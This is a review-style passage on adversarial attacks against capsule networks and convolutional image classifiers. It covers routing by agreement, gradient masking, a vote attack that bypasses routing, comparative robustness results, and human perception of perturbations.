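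Salvatore and colleagues looked instead at the shape of the region that a network assigns to each class. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network assigned the image to a chosen class with 90% confidence. They repeated this many times for each class and estimated how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. For a standard network on CIFAR-10, these images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions. Real images of one class varied in only about 10 to 20, depending on the method of estimation. If the region for "cat" extends in nearly every direction, almost any image will be close to a point in it.

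They then compared 18 networks that differed in robustness. The more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions, although even the most robust had about 250, compared with 3,060 for the standard network on the same measure. This is a correlation, and the method may partly produce it. The search starts from random noise, which varies in all directions, and stops as soon as the network is confident. If a small change makes the network confident, the final images will still vary almost as much as the noise did. The high dimension may therefore be as much a result of the network's sensitivity as an explanation for it.

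The same measurement could easily be made on a capsule network by adjusting noise until one output capsule is long and the others are short. This would be a useful test of the original idea behind capsules. If long output capsules required parts in a consistent arrangement, the resulting images should vary in far fewer directions than the starting noise, and some should look like the object.

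## Does routing by agreement protect the network?

Routing by agreement seems to give little protection against adversarial inputs. It makes a capsule network look harder to fool when the attacker computes gradients through the routing loop, but an attack that leaves routing out finds many adversarial inputs that the ordinary attack misses. In experiments that removed routing from the network itself, the network became harder to fool with one attack and, on some images, slightly easier to fool with another.

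### Two opposing arguments

The argument for protection is that an attacker must use a single perturbation to make many votes agree on a wrong class. Routing should make this even harder, because if the attacker corrupts only a few votes, the others still agree on the correct class, and routing reduces the weight of the votes that don't fit.

The argument against routing as a defense is that it strengthens any agreement it finds, including a false one. The network has no independent information about which votes to trust.

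An attacker may not need many votes. Because the scalar product grows with the length of a vote, one long vote can count for more than several shorter ones that agree perfectly. In an invented network with two classes, A and B, and three primary capsules, all three votes for A are (0.65, 0). One vote for B is (1.8, 0), and the other two are zero. With equal weights, A is ahead, with a squashed length of 0.49 against 0.45 for B. But the scalar product of the long vote with the provisional B capsule is 0.81, while that of each A vote with the provisional A capsule is only 0.32. The primary capsule with the long vote therefore moves its weight towards B, and after three rounds B wins by 0.65 to 0.50.

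If A was the correct class, routing has turned a right answer into a wrong one. A single vote could hardly do this in a network with a thousand primary capsules, but votes like the long one from a third of them would.

So routing can either repair the damage from an attack or add to it. Only experiments can show which happens more often, because that depends on the votes a trained network produces.

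### An attack that skips routing

The usual white-box attack on a capsule network targets the output capsules, so the attacker has to compute gradients back through every round of routing. The vote attack by Gu and colleagues avoids this by computing them from the averaged votes:

$$\bar{\mathbf{v}}_j = g\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}(x+\delta)\Big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of primary capsules and $g$ is the squashing function. The attack succeeds only if the altered image also fools the complete network, including routing.

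Apart from a constant factor, the average equals the weighted sum that the network computes in the first round of routing. The vote attack therefore targets the network before routing has changed the weight of any vote. If the later rounds could undo the attack's effect, many of these perturbations would fail against the complete network.

Most of the attacks succeeded. With projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10, attacking the votes instead of the output capsules lowered the capsule network's robust accuracy from 17.3% to 4.83%. ResNet18, the 18-layer residual network without the capsules, had a robust accuracy of 0%. On SVHN, with a budget of 0.047, the capsule network's robust accuracy fell from 34.82% to 8.11%, and ResNet18's was 0.06%. Without an attack, the two networks were about equally accurate, at 92% to 93% on CIFAR-10 and 94% on SVHN.

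Gu and colleagues repeated the comparison with five other attacks. One of these, the momentum iterative method, works like the basic iterative method, except that each step keeps part of the direction of the earlier ones. The table shows the capsule network's robust accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, output | CIFAR-10, votes | SVHN, output | SVHN, votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
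| Fast gradient sign method | 44.55% | 26.21% | 58.32% | 49.16% |
| Basic iterative method | 24.43% | 8.12% | 50.25% | 31.46% |
| Momentum iterative method | 21.69% | 9.20% | 40.09% | 14.22% |
| Projected gradient descent | 17.3% | 4.83% | 34.82% | 8.11% |
| DeepFool | 26.55% | 20.83% | 45.76% | 39.31% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 18.91% | 6.66% | 44.29% | 27.94% |

Attacking the votes worked better in every case, although with DeepFool the difference was only about 6 percentage points. Larger changes to the images don't explain the advantage, at least with projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10. Among the images on which both attacks fooled the network, the perturbations had an average $\ell_2$ norm of 1.10 for the output attack and 1.12 for the vote attack.

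Targeted attacks showed the same pattern. When the attacker used projected gradient descent to produce a randomly chosen wrong class, attacking the votes instead of the output raised the success rate from 65.9% to 75.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.9% to 91.7% on SVHN. In a network with the 2017 design, the same change raised the fooling rate from 77.9% to 93.4% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 94.7% on Fashion-MNIST.

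Gu and colleagues also shifted the CIFAR-10 test images by up to 2 pixels and rotated them by up to 15 degrees before attacking them. Capsules should cope well with such small changes of pose, and accuracy on unattacked images fell only from 92.8% to 86.1%. But robust accuracy fell sharply, to 5.8% under the output attack and 1.2% under the vote attack.

Routing's repeated rounds take a lot of computation, but they don't slow an attacker down enough to matter. On one graphics processor, projected gradient descent took 472 milliseconds per image through the routing loop and 415 milliseconds without it.

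### Signs of gradient masking

The two attacks search the same set of permitted perturbations. The output attack uses the lengths that decide the answer, whereas the vote attack uses a simplified substitute. If both searches were close to perfect, the output attack should do at least about as well. But for at least 12% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 26% of the SVHN images, the vote attack found an adversarial version within the budget and the output attack did not.

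This kind of failure suggests gradient masking, in which adversarial inputs still exist but the network's gradients don't lead an attacker to them. Gu and colleagues conjecture that routing is the cause, because it is the main difference between capsule networks and convolutional ones. Their results show that the output attack missed adversarial inputs, but not which step of the routing calculation made the gradients unreliable.

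The softmax function is one place where this could happen. The slope of a coupling coefficient $c$ with respect to its own score is $c(1-c)$, which is 0.25 when $c$ is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when $c$ is 0.99. The gradient is then close to zero, even though a large enough change in the score would move the weight to another class. The scores also add up over several rounds and then go through an exponential function, so a gradient that is correct for the current image may be inaccurate for a slightly different one.

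There is some evidence for this second problem. The basic iterative method ran for only 10 steps, compared with 50 for projected gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, it changed an image's pixel values by a total of 28.8 on average when it attacked the output and 43.7 when it attacked the votes. Gu and colleagues explain that the gradients from the votes are more consistent from one step to the next, so the steps build on each other. Part of the gap between the attacks may therefore come from the output attack's slow progress, and running it for many more steps might close some of that gap.

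In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner proposed a way to attack networks with masked gradients. The attacker runs the real network forwards but computes the gradient using a smooth approximation of the part that masks it. Gu and colleagues consider several rounds of routing difficult to approximate, and the vote attack avoids this problem by leaving them out.

An experiment on transfer also suggests that the gradients are masked. Perturbations made for ResNet18 fooled the capsule network 97.5% of the time. The output attack, which had full access to the capsule network, fooled it on only about 81% of the images that it had originally classified correctly. An attacker with access to a network's own gradients should normally do better than one who uses perturbations made for another network. Gu and colleagues attribute the high rate of transfer to the ResNet18 inside the capsule network, but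 that doesn't explain why the direct attack did worse. Masked gradients would explain it, assuming that the perturbation budget was the same in both experiments.

### Is the remaining advantage real?

Even under the vote attack, the capsule network kept a robust accuracy of 4.83% on CIFAR-10, while ResNet18's fell to zero. Gu and colleagues decline to call this real robustness, partly because the capsule network has more parameters, with about 1.3 million weights in its vote matrices alone, which makes the comparison uneven. They also expect a better attack to lower the figure further.

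The second and more serious reason is that robust accuracy under a particular attack is only an upper limit on robust accuracy under the best possible attack. Gu and colleagues' variations of their own attack show how loose this limit can be. When they squashed each vote before averaging, projected gradient descent left a robust accuracy of 4.06%. When they computed a separate loss for each vote and averaged the losses, it left 43.31%, because a few votes with very large losses dominated the gradient. Someone who had tried only the second version would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

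*Adversarial Attacks for Convolutional Neural Networks and Capsule Networks*, a master's thesis by Caramia (2021), tests the vote attack on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. With a budget of 0.04, projected gradient descent left a robust accuracy of 0.19% when it attacked the output and 0.17% when it attacked the votes. Caramia concludes that the vote attack is still stronger, but the difference is only two of the 10,000 test images. The output attack worked almost perfectly without bypassing routing.

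The experiment is a weak test of gradient masking, since the network classified only 51% of the unaltered images correctly and neither attack could do much better at that budget. The small gap may also have a simpler cause. With 100 classes, every coupling coefficient starts at 0.01. If one vote has a scalar product of 2 with its provisional output and the others have zero, its coefficient rises only to about 0.07 in the second round, compared with 0.45 when there are ten classes. Three rounds may then change the coefficients too little to mask the gradients much. Caramia didn't report the coefficients, so this is only a possibility, but it would mean that routing masks gradients less when there are more classes.

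### Removing routing from the network

Another way to test routing is to train networks with and without it and attack them in the same way. Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues (2023) did this in *RobCaps* with the deeper network DeepCaps. They trained the original, with three rounds of routing; a version with one round, which they count as no routing; and a version with self-routing in the last layer.

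The table shows the results of the Carlini-Wagner attack. Mean distortion is the average $\ell_2$ size of the perturbation.

| Version of DeepCaps | MNIST, fooling rate | MNIST, mean distortion | GTSRB, fooling rate | GTSRB, mean distortion | CIFAR-10, fooling rate | CIFAR-10, mean distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With routing | 86.8% | 1.24 | 98.8% | 1.16 | 100% | 0.34 |
| Without routing | 74.0% | 1.62 | 84.11% | 1.27 | 100% | 0.46 |
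| With self-routing | 48.6% | 2.28 | 54.4% | 1.02 | 99.2% | 0.52 |

Routing seems to have made the network easier to fool. Without routing, the attack failed more often on digits and traffic signs and needed larger perturbations on all three datasets. Gradient masking by the routing loop can't explain this result, because masking would have made the network with routing look more robust.

But the attack normally refines a perturbation over many steps, and here it stopped after at most 10 on MNIST and 5 on CIFAR-10. A low fooling rate may only mean that the attack was still making progress when it ended. This is a particular concern for self-routing, whose advantage nearly disappeared on CIFAR-10. Self-routing also had the lowest mean distortion on traffic signs, which would make sense if the attack had enough steps to succeed only on the easiest images and the average left out the failures.

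The sample was small as well. Marchisio and colleagues describe using 500 test images, for which a difference of 13 percentage points on MNIST is too large to be chance in the choice of images. It could still come from chance differences between one training run and another. (With 500 images, every rate should be a multiple of 0.2%, so the 84.11% must come from a different sample or contain an error.)

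Projected gradient descent gave a different result. On MNIST, Marchisio and colleagues found the network with routing slightly more robust than the one without it. They present CIFAR-10 as a contrast, but their result there also favours routing, since they write that accuracy fell faster without it as the allowed perturbation grew. This doesn't support their conclusion that routing "does not improve the classification capability" on harder images. They could still be right in their broader conclusion that routing adds little to robustness.

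*Capsule Networks Robustness against Adversarial Attacks and Affine Transformations* (De Marco, 2020) is an earlier master's thesis by one of the same researchers. It reports an experiment with identical Carlini-Wagner figures and describes the projected gradient descent results in more detail. The network with routing did better on MNIST. On traffic signs, all three versions behaved alike. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell slightly faster without routing, but De Marco also writes that the version without routing did slightly better at high budgets. Both statements can be true only if the curves cross, in which case neither version is more robust overall.

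The small advantage of routing under projected gradient descent could result from gradient masking, since the attack had to go through the routing loop. An attack on the votes of both networks would help settle this, because it would avoid the loop in each. Neither the thesis nor the later paper includes such an attack.

De Marco also looked at the outputs and coupling coefficients for individual images, including a photograph of a car that he had shifted, rotated or resized but not adversarially perturbed. Both versions of the network classified it as a truck, but the output capsule for "truck" had a length of 0.92 with routing and 0.79 without. Routing had given the wrong class the most weight. For the original photograph, routing strengthened the correct class in the same way, though less, increasing the length of its capsule from 0.85 to 0.88.

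In another example, De Marco attacked a handwritten digit using projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.03. Only the version of the network with routing misclassified it. But he reports that routing helped on most MNIST images, especially when the perturbation was small. His explanation for the error is that the vote matrices can link features of the altered image to the wrong class, and routing then amplifies these false links along with the correct ones.

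These cases illustrate the argument against routing, but they can't show how often it applies. De Marco chose the images. The versions he compared also had different learned weights, because he trained each separately.

### What routing does for other tasks

*Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (Gu, Tresp and Hu, 2021) examines distorted digits, overlapping digits and the way capsules represent an object's appearance. Despite its broad title, it leaves out adversarial perturbations because new attacks and defences kept overturning earlier results, which made a firm conclusion difficult.

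They trained networks on MNIST and tested them on affNIST, the set of distorted digits that Sabour and colleagues had used. They began with a simplified capsule network that had no routing and used the same vote matrices for all primary capsules. It classified 93.6% of the distorted digits correctly, and adding routing lowered this to 90.1%.

They also questioned the earlier evidence that capsule networks are more robust to such distortions than convolutional networks. The convolutional network in that comparison lacked global average pooling, a common layer that averages each pattern detector's responses over the whole image. A convolutional network with this layer scored 94.1% with less than half as many parameters as the capsule network, which scored 79%.

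Routing did help with overlapping digits. The capsule network identified both digits in 93.3% of the images with routing and 90.1% without it. Gu, Tresp and Hu attribute the improvement to the extra flexibility that routing and the separate vote matrices give the network. A convolutional network with larger kernels still did better than the capsule network.

The last test measured how many of a capsule's numbers change when one aspect of a digit changes, such as its angle. If only a few change, the capsule describes that aspect separately from the others, as its designers hoped. Gu, Tresp and Hu used a score that is higher when fewer numbers change. For rotation, it was 0.0325 without routing and 0.0031 with it. Squashing and the class-conditional reconstruction both raised the score, and convolutional networks can use either without routing.

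## Are capsule networks harder to fool than convolutional networks?

Capsule networks are not consistently harder to fool than convolutional networks. They often look harder to fool under simple gradient attacks, but the result depends on the attack, the dataset and the particular networks compared. When Gu and colleagues attacked the votes directly, their capsule network lost most of its advantage.

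### Early claims of an advantage

Hinton and colleagues attacked their EM routing network and a convolutional network on smallNORB, a dataset of toy images in five classes. The capsule network had 310,000 parameters and an error rate of 1.8%, compared with 4.2 million parameters and 5.2% for the convolutional network. At the same budget, the fast gradient sign method reduced the convolutional network's accuracy far more. With a budget of 0.2, the convolutional network's accuracy fell well below the 20% expected from guessing, while the capsule network's never fell below 20%. The capsule network also withstood targeted attacks and the basic iterative method better.

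These budgets may not be comparable with those in other experiments. Hinton and colleagues rescaled each image's pixel values to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the budgets apply to the rescaled values, a budget of 0.2 is a fifth of the image's standard deviation, which is usually much less than a fifth of the range from black to white.

They also checked for one kind of gradient masking. An earlier defence had seemed robust only because its gradients were about 16 orders of magnitude too small for the computer to handle reliably. The capsule network's gradients were only about 100 times smaller than the convolutional network's, and fewer of them were exactly zero. This rules out gradients that are too small to use, but not gradients that point in unhelpful directions. An accuracy that stays above 20% isn't reassuring either. Heavy random noise would only reduce a network to guessing,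 but a good attack can push its accuracy far below chance, as happened to the convolutional network.

Their last test gives more reason to doubt that capsule networks are harder to fool. They made adversarial inputs using one convolutional network and tried them on the capsule network and on a second convolutional network. The capsule network did not do noticeably better than the second convolutional network. If it had far fewer adversarial inputs close to each image, it should probably have resisted these too.

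Hahn and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They replaced only the last two layers of ResNet20, a 20-layer residual network, with capsule layers that used dynamic routing, EM routing or self-routing. They compared the resulting networks with the original ResNet20 and with a version that had a convolutional layer in place of average pooling. That version had about 0.9 million parameters, the same as the self-routing network, so a difference between those two can't come from size alone.

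Each network was attacked only on images it had classified correctly. Under the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.1, both convolutional networks were much easier to fool than the capsule networks, and the self-routing capsule network was the hardest to fool. Adding capsules to each layer made self-routing networks even harder to fool, but often made networks with routing by agreement easier to fool. Adding a second capsule layer helped self-routing networks only against untargeted attacks.

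Self-routing does not look for agreement among votes, so agreement can't explain its lead. Hahn and colleagues suggest that the network averages the predictions of many capsules, which cancels their individual errors. This works well when the errors are independent, but an attacker tries to push all the predictions in the same direction. A single gradient step may do this badly where a longer attack would succeed, so their main result is weak evidence of robustness.

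The 2017 design had already done worse in an informal test. The programmer jsikyoon (2017) published some of the first attacks on a capsule network, in *adv_attack_capsnet*, in early November 2017, around the time the EM routing paper by Hinton and colleagues became public. The test compared a capsule network with a simple convolutional network on MNIST, where both were about 99% accurate. The table shows their accuracy under four attacks. The budgets appear to be steps on the 0 to 255 scale. The last two attacks aim at the class that the network ranks as least likely.

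| Attack | Convolutional, ε = 20 | Capsule, ε = 20 | Convolutional, ε = 50 | Capsule, ε = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 92.0% | 85.4% | 52.9% | 72.1% |
| Basic iterative method | 91.5% | 80.0% | 62.3% | 42.3% |
| Least likely class, one step | 95.1% | 88.0% | 51.1% | 43.1% |
| Least likely class, repeated steps | 96.4% | 93.3% | 55.0% | 73.3% |

The capsule network did worse under all four attacks at every budget from 10 to 30. At 50, each network did better under two of the attacks. But the attacks were not very strong. At the largest budget, the basic iterative method harmed the convolutional network less than a single step did, which suggests that its five steps were poorly chosen.

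### Networks with equal accuracy

Michels and colleagues built pairs of networks whose accuracies on unaltered images differed by at most 0.25 percentage points on each of four datasets. Accuracies ranged from 99.4% on MNIST to 88.2% on CIFAR-10. The team used a small version of the 2017 capsule network for MNIST and other capsule designs for the harder datasets.

For each dataset, they ran DeepFool and the boundary attack on 1,000 images and the Carlini-Wagner attack on 500, with randomly chosen target classes. They also computed universal perturbations, enlarging each one until the network's accuracy fell below 50%. For all four attacks, a larger perturbation suggests a more robust network. Each cell below gives the average $\ell_2$ norm of the perturbations, with the convolutional network first and the capsule network second.

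| Dataset | Carlini-Wagner | Boundary | DeepFool | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.40 / 1.82 | 3.07 / 3.26 | 1.07 / 2.02 | 6.71 / 11.45 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.51 / 0.50 | 1.24 / 0.93 | 0.31 / 0.55 | 2.61 / 5.31 |
| SVHN | 0.67 / 0.60 | 2.42 / 1.88 | 0.41 / 0.80 | 2.46 / 8.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.37 / 0.23 | 1.38 / 0.72 | 0.23 / 0.16 | 2.45 / 2.70 |

Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, the capsule network was harder to fool than the convolutional network on MNIST, about equally hard on Fashion-MNIST, slightly easier on SVHN and clearly easier on CIFAR-10. The capsule network seems more resistant to DeepFool, which needed larger changes to fool it on every dataset except CIFAR-10.

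DeepFool probably failed to find the smallest perturbations for the capsule networks. It is untargeted, unlike the Carlini-Wagner attack. Every successful targeted perturbation is also a successful untargeted one, so the smallest untargeted perturbation can't be larger than the smallest targeted one. As expected, DeepFool's average perturbations are always smaller than Carlini-Wagner's for the convolutional networks, but they are larger on three datasets for the capsule networks. On SVHN, for example, DeepFool's average is 0.80 and Carlini-Wagner's is 0.60. The two attacks used different random samples of images, but that is unlikely to explain such a regular pattern. DeepFool assumes that the boundaries between classes are flat, which may be a poor approximation for a capsule network.

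The boundary attack is useful here because it doesn't compute gradients, so gradient masking can't distort its results. Those results put the two kinds of network in the same order as the Carlini-Wagner results on all four datasets. But the boundary attack's perturbations are much larger, so it stopped far from the smallest ones that would fool the networks. An untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack on both kinds of network would have been a better replacement for DeepFool.

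Michels and colleagues then tested whether perturbations made for each network also fooled the other. Across the datasets and in both directions, 0.8% to 3.8% of the Carlini-Wagner perturbations succeeded, compared with 0.9% to 14.1% for DeepFool and 8.8% to 26.1% for the boundary attack. The Carlini-Wagner rates are low partly because those perturbations counted as successful only if the second network chose the intended wrong class.

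These rates are far below the 97.5% that Gu and colleagues found when they transferred perturbations from ResNet18 to their capsule network. The attacks had different aims. An attack that minimizes the perturbation stops just across one network's decision boundary, which is unlikely to be in exactly the same place in another network. An attack with a fixed limit on the perturbation's size can push the image much further. Gu and colleagues' capsule network also contained a ResNet18, so the two networks had much in common.

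Michels and colleagues found that universal perturbations transferred better, especially from convolutional to capsule networks. The smaller perturbations made for convolutional networks worked well on capsule networks, while the larger ones made for capsule networks were less effective on convolutional networks. This casts doubt on the last column of the table. If a small perturbation made for a convolutional network fools a capsule network on many images, the attack that used the capsule network's own gradients may have missed such perturbations and found only a much larger one.

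They concluded that capsule networks are not generally more robust than convolutional networks, and that it is hard to say which kind is more vulnerable. Their results support this, although they used different capsule designs on different datasets. The change in ranking between MNIST and CIFAR-10 might therefore be due as much to the designs as to the images.

### Deeper networks

Marchisio and colleagues compared DeepCaps with ResNet20 and reported large differences in both directions. The table shows robust accuracy under projected gradient descent.

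| Dataset | Budget | DeepCaps | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.05 | 1.20% | 86.78% |
| GTSRB | 0.02 | 50.35% | 18.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 37.49% | 1.41% |

They infer that capsules help more on complex images. But the MNIST result may reflect a weakness of DeepCaps in particular, because a three-layer capsule network with the 2017 design did much better. That network was only slightly less robust than ResNet20 at small perturbation budgets and became more robust at a budget of about 0.065.

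On CIFAR-10, DeepCaps was harder to fool than ResNet20, but still easy to fool. It classified 91.5% of the unaltered images correctly, but an attack with a budget of 0.005 made it misclassify more than half of those. That budget is little more than one step on the 0 to 255 scale, and about a sixth of the budget that Gu and colleagues used. The attack may have been easier because Marchisio and colleagues enlarged the images to 64×64 pixels, which gave the attacker four times as many values to change.

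They also built a convolutional network with the same depth as DeepCaps and a similar layout, but no capsules. This network is a fairer comparison than ResNet20, which has a different structure and fewer parameters. Under projected gradient descent, DeepCaps was harder to fool than this network at every perturbation budget they tested on traffic signs and CIFAR-10.

The Carlini-Wagner attack also favoured capsules. The table gives the average $\ell_2$ norm of the perturbations, with the fooling rate in brackets.

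| Dataset | Three-layer capsule network | DeepCaps | Similar convolutional network | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.59 (98.6%) | 1.24 (86.8%) | 0.95 (100%) | 0.94 (100%) |
| GTSRB | 1.31 (100%) | 1.16 (98.8%) | 0.59 (100%) | 0.34 (100%) |
| CIFAR-10 | not tested | 0.34 (100%) | 0.23 (100%) | 0.12 (100%) |

The attack could again take at most 10 steps on MNIST and 5 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, it also had to make the wrong class score 0.5 higher than the correct one. That margin may be harder to reach with a capsule network, because lengthening one output capsule doesn't automatically shorten the others.

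None of these attacks avoided routing, so gradient masking could account for some of DeepCaps' lead. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since DeepCaps without repeated rounds of routing did even better against the Carlini-Wagner attack. So capsules may give some protection against short attacks that does not depend on routing. A longer attack on both DeepCaps and the similar convolutional network would show how much of that protection remains.

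With projected gradient descent, transferred attacks followed the same pattern as direct ones. On MNIST, perturbations made for ResNet20 harmed DeepCaps more than those made for DeepCaps harmed ResNet20, while on traffic signs and CIFAR-10 DeepCaps was more robust. Carlini-Wagner perturbations hardly transferred. DeepCaps correctly classified 95.4% of the traffic signs altered to fool ResNet20, about the same as its accuracy on unaltered signs. ResNet20 correctly classified 94.0% of the signs altered to fool DeepCaps, a difference of only seven signs out of 500.

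Marchisio and colleagues also tested the networks on images that they had randomly shifted, rotated and resized. ResNet20 classified 89.75% of these traffic signs correctly and DeepCaps 81.14%, but DeepCaps did better under projected gradient descent attacks. A network that is more accurate on unfamiliar viewpoints can therefore be easier to attack.

### Why the experiments disagree

The sharpest conflict is on CIFAR-10, where two groups used the Carlini-Wagner attack and got opposite rankings. Michels and colleagues needed an average perturbation of 0.37 to fool the convolutional network and 0.23 to fool the capsule network. Marchisio and colleagues needed 0.12 and 0.23 for their two convolutional networks and 0.34 for DeepCaps. Across the two experiments, the averages for convolutional networks range from 0.12 to 0.37, a factor of three. This is a larger difference than either group found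 between the two kinds of network.

Image size makes the difference even larger. Enlarging an image from 32×32 to 64×64 by copying each pixel into a block of four doubles the $\ell_2$ norm of the same visible change. By that rough conversion, the 0.34 for DeepCaps corresponds to 0.17 on a 32×32 image, and the 0.12 for ResNet20 to 0.06. Marchisio and colleagues may have found capsules more robust because their convolutional networks were unusually easy to fool.

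The kind of image doesn't explain the disagreement on its own. When Marchisio and colleagues used projected gradient descent, DeepCaps was easier to fool than the convolutional network on digits and harder to fool on photographs. Michels and colleagues tested a capsule network with the Carlini-Wagner attack and found the opposite for both kinds of image. Anyone who claims that capsules generally help with complex images has to explain both results.

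On MNIST, the measure of perturbation size may matter more. Both groups found capsule networks harder to fool with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which minimises the $\ell_2$ norm. Capsule networks did worse against attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ limit, both in jsikyoon's test and for DeepCaps under projected gradient descent. An $\ell_2$ attack can concentrate its changes on a few pixels, while an $\ell_\infty$ attack has to spread them out. Capsule networks might cope better with concentrated changes because these disturb fewer votes. None of these experiments tested this explanation, and the attacks also differed in other ways.

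The size of the advantage depends on the strength of the attack. Most of the favourable results come from a single gradient step or a short iterative attack, and no comparison in this group included an attack designed around routing. The choice of budget can also exaggerate a difference. As the budget grows, every network's accuracy falls from above 90% towards zero. If one network fails at slightly smaller budgets than another, their accuracies can differ greatly in the middle of this range and hardly at all at either end. The CIFAR-10 accuracies of 37.49% and 1.41% both come from a single budget.

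Some comparisons are uneven because the networks have very different numbers of parameters. Hu, Han and colleagues report in *MSPCaps* (2025) that DeepCaps has about 13.5 million, while Hahn and colleagues give about 0.3 million for ResNet20. But size can't explain all the results that favour capsule networks. The EM routing network was far smaller than the convolutional network it beat, and the self-routing network was the same size as one of the convolutional networks it was compared with.

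Accuracy on unaltered images can also distort a comparison, because robust accuracy counts as errors even the images that a network would have misclassified without an attack. Hinton and colleagues matched the accuracy of their two networks when they tested unfamiliar viewpoints, but they attacked fully trained networks whose error rates differed by 3.4 percentage points. That difference is too small to explain a large gap under attack. Matching the accuracy, as Michels and colleagues did, removes this problem, but the networks still differ in design and in how well each attack works on them.

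### Comparisons since 2025

Hu and colleagues tested a newer design that uses a residual network to describe the image at three scales and forms capsules at each scale. It compares the votes from different scales, without repeated rounds of comparison, and gives more weight to those that agree. The small version has 344,300 parameters and reaches 88.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the large version has 10.9 million parameters and reaches 92.88%.

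Hu and colleagues attacked both versions with the fast gradient sign method and 10 steps of the basic iterative method. The large version kept high accuracy as the allowed perturbation grew. The small version started almost 14 percentage points ahead of the original capsule network but fell below it when the allowed perturbation exceeded 0.01. The researchers attribute this drop to the small version's limited number of parameters.

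This experiment compares capsule networks only with each other, so it doesn't show whether the new design is more robust than a convolutional network. The large version was stable under two simple attacks, but a stronger attack is needed to confirm this. Its routing has no loop, but the attacker's gradients still pass through a softmax and a step that keeps only the best match in each group of votes. An attack on the votes before that step would test whether the gradients are misleading.

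Work on other networks in 2026 sets a higher standard for testing. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each network. It reports that Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to retest more than 50 defended networks, and that in most cases the original tests had overstated robust accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. One of the four attacks, Square, uses no gradients, which would make it especially useful for testing capsule networks.

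*KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) compares several versions of projected gradient descent on Kolmogorov-Arnold networks. These networks, another alternative to standard designs, learn a function for each connection instead of a single weight. The most robust network kept an accuracy of about 54.6% on CIFAR-10 whether the attack ran for 10 steps or 50, so 10 steps were enough for the attack to reach nearly its full effect. The published capsule comparisons lack a similar check, which would be easy to add.

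They also lack formal guarantees, which are proofs that no perturbation up to a given size can change the network's prediction for a particular image, however good the attack is. Randomised smoothing can provide such a guarantee, with high probability, for perturbations measured by the $\ell_2$ norm. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the class the network predicts most often. Because it uses only the network's predictions, it would work for both capsule and convolutional networks, and gradient masking would not affect it.

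Adversarial training, which uses adversarial inputs labelled with their correct class, affects robustness much more than the choice between capsule and convolutional networks. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a ResNet18 trained with a fast version of this method was about 50.5% accurate on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. At almost the same budget, the normally trained networks that Gu and colleagues tested, with and without capsules, were less than 5% accurate under the strongest attacks in their study.

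## Are the changes really invisible to people?

Some of the changes that fool capsule networks are probably too small for people to see, and others are easy to notice. Whether people can see a change depends on its size, on the image, and on where in the image the attack makes it. Most experiments on capsule networks report only the size of the change, measured by a norm, and don't test whether people can see it. Several groups have shown adversarial images to human observers, but nearly all of those images were made to fool other kinds of network.

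### Why a norm is only a stand-in for visibility

Gu and colleagues' budget of 0.031 lets each pixel value change by about 8 brightness levels out of 255. Brightening a speck by 8 levels has the same norm in any image, but the speck may stand out on a plain grey wall, where neighbouring pixels hardly differ, while it disappears on gravel, where they already differ by 50 levels.

A norm can also exaggerate a change. If a 32×32 image of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, every black pixel turns white and every white pixel turns black. No change could have a larger norm, but a person would see the same stripes. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes this point with slight shifts and rotations. It also objects that norms treat all pixels alike, although some, such as those along edges, matter more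 to people.

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested whether any norm of the usual family could match human perception. The family is

$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_k|\delta_k|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

The Euclidean norm has $p=2$, and the formula approaches the $\ell_\infty$ norm as $p$ grows. Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a perturbation step by step. They stopped when the image looked just noticeably different from the original. The analysis covers the 42 of 68 participants who passed every attention check.

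If a perturbation changes $s$ values by the same amount $a$, its norm is $a\,s^{1/p}$, so two perturbations with the same $s$ and $a$ have the same norm for any $p$. Sen and colleagues compared two such perturbations of the cat image, each changing the red value of 288 pixels. The median participant noticed the change at 62 levels when the pixels were scattered at random but at only 37 levels when they were around the cat's eyes, a difference that no choice of $p$ can account for.

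The size of the changed area also matters. On the same photograph, a change to an 8×12-pixel rectangle became noticeable at 35 levels, and a change to a 101×101-pixel square at 12 levels.

Sen and colleagues also tested perturbations made to fool a convolutional network. People noticed these at a median of about 4 levels per value for a single-step attack on the panda, and about 2 levels for projected gradient descent on the macaw. When every value in the macaw picture was instead moved equally towards mid-grey, people noticed only at about 8.5 levels. So adversarial noise can be easier to see than a smooth change of the same size. The test was demanding for an attacker, because participants knew that the image was changing and could go back to the original at any time.

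Some researchers measure similarity with a trained neural network instead of a norm. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) examined one such measure, LPIPS, which compares a network's internal responses to two images. Across seven kinds of attack, LPIPS correlated well with how easily people noticed the changes. But Sen and colleagues also tested a measure based on a network's internal responses, and it did not fit their data. Of the measures they tested, the norm with $p=3$ fit best, but still not well.

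### What human observers notice

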